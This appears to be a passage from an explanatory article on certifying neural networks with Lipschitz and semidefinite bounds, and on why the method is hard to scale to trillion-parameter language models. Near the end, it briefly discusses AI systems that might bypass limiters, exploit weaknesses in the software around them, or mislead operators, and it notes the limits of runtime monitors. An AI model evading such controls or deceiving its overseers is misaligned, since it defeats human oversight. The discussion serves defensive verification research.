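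An existing model cannot get these guarantees without retraining. Dividing its outputs by its Lipschitz constant L makes the constant 1, but it also divides every margin by L, so the certified radii stay the same. Replacing its weight matrices with the nearest orthogonal ones changes the function it computes. Brau and colleagues note that even a much better estimate of L may help little, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the data. A language model's attention layers would also have to be redesigned before retraining.

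## Can semidefinite certificates reach frontier-scale models?

Size is the most obvious obstacle to certifying the largest AI models, and it is easy to estimate. Developers of the strongest models do not publish their networks' dimensions, but some developers of open-weight models do.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest. It is the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026), the company's product site. Kimi's model card lists 93 layers, all but one of which contain 896 routed experts and two shared ones, each with 3,072 neurons. The router picks 16 routed experts for each token, and the shared experts process every token.

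Each token therefore uses 18 experts per layer, or 5.1 million of about 254 million neurons across 92 layers. A certificate for a fixed choice of experts can leave out the other neurons. The table compares Kimi K3 with two other models, using dimensions from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The neuron counts and memory sizes are calculated from the published dimensions, not reported by the developers. The calculations use 8 bytes per matrix entry and leave out attention and Kimi K3's one layer without experts.

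| Model | Parameters | Neurons | Neurons used per token | One matrix over all neurons used | One matrix per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 51 terabytes | 6.6 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 72 million | 1.3 million | 14 terabytes | 3.7 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 254 million | 5.1 million | 207 terabytes | 24 gigabytes |

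DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 13 times as many parameters as Mistral Large but needs smaller matrices, because each token uses few of its neurons.

### One layer at a time

For a single token, the feedforward layers form a chain, so the semidefinite constraint splits into blocks as in Chordal-LipSDP. In Kimi K3, a block with one layer's 55,296 active neurons and its 7,168 inputs takes 31 gigabytes to store, and its Cholesky factorisation takes 81 seconds at 10¹² operations per second. Because the neurons are gated units with two signals each, a full description needs almost twice as many rows. Each block then takes 111 gigabytes to store and nine minutes to factorise, and factorising all 92 blocks takes 14 hours.

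Ordinary hardware can handle this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the rented machines available to entrants, one of which has 256 gigabytes of memory.

Finding the best certificate takes far more memory than checking one. Neighbouring blocks share the 7,168 entries of the token's vector, and deciding how to divide the shared part adds 25.7 million unknowns per layer. For one layer, the part of an interior-point solver's Newton matrix that covers these unknowns would take 5.3 petabytes. An ECLipsE-style greedy method avoids these unknowns, but its bounds loosen with depth.

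A first-order solver like SDP-FO avoids the Newton matrix. If it took 1,000 steps with 100 matrix-vector products each, it would need about 10¹⁷ operations for one token, or roughly a day at the same speed. The result could then be checked by factorising the blocks. But 1,000 steps may be far too few, because the vanishing interiors that Ueda and colleagues found in deep networks can slow such solvers.

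### Depth, context and rounding

Bounds that multiply from layer to layer grow exponentially with depth. Suppose that every attention layer and every feedforward layer, including its normalisation, had a Lipschitz constant of 1, which would be remarkably low. With ordinary residual connections, each layer would double the bound, and 93 of each kind would bring it to about 10⁵⁶. Keeping the bound below 100 would require a constant of about 0.025 for each of the 186 layers. Kimi K3 uses a modified connection called Attention Residuals, which would need its own quadratic constraint.

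The estimate for a single token also ignores attention, which connects every pair of tokens in a text. A text of 1,000 tokens has 7.2 million vector entries at each layer of Kimi K3, and one dense matrix over them takes 411 terabytes, or 452 exabytes at the model's full context of 1,048,576 tokens. Splitting the matrix by cliques does not help, because the tokens form a single clique. If the time for Ataei's full relaxation kept growing as the cube of the number of tokens, 1,000 tokens would take more than five years even for one GPT-2 head.

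Some models use only part of the context. In some of its layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges the stored text four tokens at a time, scores the merged entries and attends to the 1,024 with the highest scores. For a text of a million tokens, it selects from about 250,000 entries. Like the choice of experts, this selection can change abruptly when scores tie, so a local certificate must also prove that the same entries remain selected. The choice of experts doesn't have this problem in the first three layers, which use a hash of the token instead of a score.

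Low-precision arithmetic creates jumps throughout a model's computation. Kimi K3 stores its weights in 4 bits and its activations in 8. The weights are fixed, so a certificate can use their rounded values, but the activations change with the input. In the common 8-bit format with three fraction bits, neighbouring values are about 7 to 12.5 per cent apart, so two almost identical numbers on either side of a rounding threshold end up that far apart.

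Because of rounding, the deployed model strictly speaking has no finite Lipschitz constant. A certificate can only bound the change in the model's output by L times the change in its input, plus an allowance for rounding error, which later layers can amplify.

Rounding causes disputes even in small networks. A counterexample that one program finds close to a decision boundary may fail when another program runs the same network. The 2026 competition therefore checked all counterexamples with one fixed software version. An entrant still received full points if the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use such a result to penalise a verifier that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the results reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

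### The largest networks in bound propagation

The best verifiers in the competition combine bound propagation on a GPU with branching. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters.

The transformers in the competition are much smaller. Two image classifiers have two or three layers with three attention heads each. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training and avoids layer normalisation's steep slopes. Larger targets may follow, since Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal aimed at large GPT models.

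Branching can become much slower even when a network grows only a little. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. Widening one seven-layer network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but the verifier timed out on 14.3 per cent of images, up from 6.6 per cent, and certified accuracy fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent. At a perturbation four times as large, widening barely changed the time-out rate.

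### Splitting verification across accelerators

Developers train large models by dividing their matrices among many GPUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) applies two such methods to bound propagation on two 48-gigabyte GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices that carry the bounds backwards through the network. This halves the memory, but it loosens the bounds in deeper networks, because the method switches to simple intervals inside the divided parts. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the bounds matched the single-GPU result at two layers but differed from it by up to 5.6 at four layers and up to 792 at six.

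Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the weights across GPUs. The GPUs assemble each full weight matrix just before using it and delete it afterwards. The calculation is otherwise unchanged, so the bounds are bitwise identical to those computed without sharding.

| Network | Divided among the GPUs | Peak memory, one GPU | Peak memory, each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Weights and coefficients | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
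| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | Weights only | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | Weights only | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Convolutional classifier, 100 classes | Weights only | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

The first network has about 1.07 billion weights, far more than VGG-16, but only one hidden layer. The test measured memory use and did not check whether the bounds proved anything useful.

The method saved no memory on the convolutional classifier because the classifier's weights take only 95 megabytes. The optimised slopes that α-CROWN stores for its neurons, which the method does not divide, take more than 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose splitting the slopes next. They also ran the method on one of the competition's transformers, which has about 75,000 parameters.

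About 230 of these GPUs could hold Kimi K3's weights in 32-bit numbers. If every active neuron in the last layer needed its own slopes for the roughly 5 million neurons before it, one set of slopes would take 1.1 terabytes for a single token. Enough GPUs could store this too, but the extra memory would not tighten the bounds. Relaxing one operation at a time would probably loosen them far more in Kimi K3 than in a single GPT-2 block.

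### What a sensitivity bound would establish

Even if an engineer overcame all these obstacles and proved a Lipschitz bound for a language model, the bound would show only that the model's predictions are stable, not that they are correct, a limitation of such bounds that Brau and colleagues stress. The certificate could show that a model keeps refusing a dangerous request when the input changes slightly, or that it keeps complying with one.

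The size of the certified region also matters more for text than for images. A small ball around an image contains many other images, whereas one around a word's vector may contain no other word, in which case the certificate covers only the original text.

Suppose the nearest other word is at distance 1 and the model scores its preferred next word 5 points above the runner-up, which makes it about 150 times as likely. The certified radius is m/(√2 L), where m is the 5-point margin and L is the Lipschitz bound, so it extends to the other word only if L is below about 3.5. For Newhouse and colleagues' most accurate transformer, L was 10²⁶⁴.

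Better descriptions of the inputs can make certificates more informative. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Certificates for balls of radius 0.002 could not distinguish the heads, but certificates for sets built from groups of five paraphrases could. Certificates for small balls may still be useful for internal changes, such as those from compressing a model's weights.

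A model's answer usually contains many tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. To prove that a 500-token answer stays the same, an engineer needs 500 certificates, one for each token. Someone must still judge whether that answer is safe.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for proving that an AI system is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. A semidefinite program could serve as the verifier, but it would not provide the world model or the specification.

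Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a world model establishes little about harm in the real world. Proving that a system will never help cause an epidemic, for example, would require an accurate model of biology and of how people behave. This objection does not depend on how well the verifier scales. It is stronger for some applications than for others, since engineers have good models of aircraft and power converters but not of societies.

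*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that verifying learned models runs into fundamental complexity barriers as the models become more capable. Like the NP-hardness results, these barriers concern the worst case and do not show how hard a particular network is to verify.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that, however much computing power is available, any fixed, sound proof system fails on some instances because they contain more information than the system can describe. This rules out a universal safety verifier, but a particular semidefinite certificate can still be checked with a finite calculation.

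Writing the specification may be the harder problem in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Automatic translation of ordinary language into formal rules usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a verifier may prove a statement that nobody intended. None of the surveyed approaches is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work.

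### Certifying a component

All three parts of the framework already exist for small systems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, and the specifications define which advice is acceptable in each situation. Another benchmark uses a neural controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second network replaces the camera and generates images from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof therefore covers the images this network can generate, but not necessarily everything a real camera might capture.

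A third benchmark requires a proof that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The benchmark models the drone's dynamics with a network trained to approximate the physics, so the proof needs a margin for the network's error before it applies to a real drone.

Semidefinite bounds have an advantage here because such proofs often have to cover a large region of states instead of a small ball. Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove this advantage for random networks with one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Over a ball of fixed radius, α-CROWN's bound grows at least in proportion to d, while the semidefinite bound stays below a fixed limit as d grows. Over a box, the semidefinite bound grows at most as √d. Branching can tighten linear bounds by dividing the region, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with d.

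Small networks can also act as filters for language models. In one competition benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for known rephrasings of a question. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rephrasing could fall outside the box.

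Another approach is to treat the large model as the uncertain block in a feedback loop. Suppose a language model controls the one-state plant x' = −x + kw, and a limiter keeps its output w within |w| ≤ |x|. The limiter enforces the gain constraint whatever the model does, so the earlier certificate proves stability for |k| < 1. The certificate's variable p is still a single number, whether the model has a thousand parameters or 2.8 trillion. But the proof covers only the plant's state x, so it does not rule out the model misleading its operators.

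The limiter also has to work as designed, and the model must not be able to bypass it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the software around AI systems, partly because agents might exploit weaknesses in it. It adds that proofs can secure many vulnerable components but cannot remove every risk.

Blocking unsafe actions also has limits. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring systems while they run is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

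### AI systems that find proofs

AI systems that write formal proofs could speed up much of this work, but they cannot change the optimal value of a semidefinite program. LipSDP's bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is 2 however good the solver is, but a prover that isn't limited to this program can simplify the network to x and prove the exact Lipschitz constant, 1. AI systems might find similar simplifications in larger networks, or new quadratic constraints like the ones for repeated ReLU.

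No prover can establish a bound below the true constant or prove robustness where a harmful perturbation exists. A proof also depends on the model's particular weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes in Kimi K3 at 4 bits each. Unless a prover finds regular patterns in the weights, it has no obvious way to keep the proof short.

AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck by "vibe coding", or instructing an AI system to write the code. It came second in the 2026 competition's main track, with 2,279 points to 2,344 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. The organisers listed no incorrect results for Vibecheck, one for α,β-CROWN, and 955 for Agate, an early prototype by David Shriver.

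A good competition score does not prove that a verifier's code is correct. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to produce a proof of each property they report as true. A formally verified certifier could then check each proof, even if an AI system wrote the verifier.
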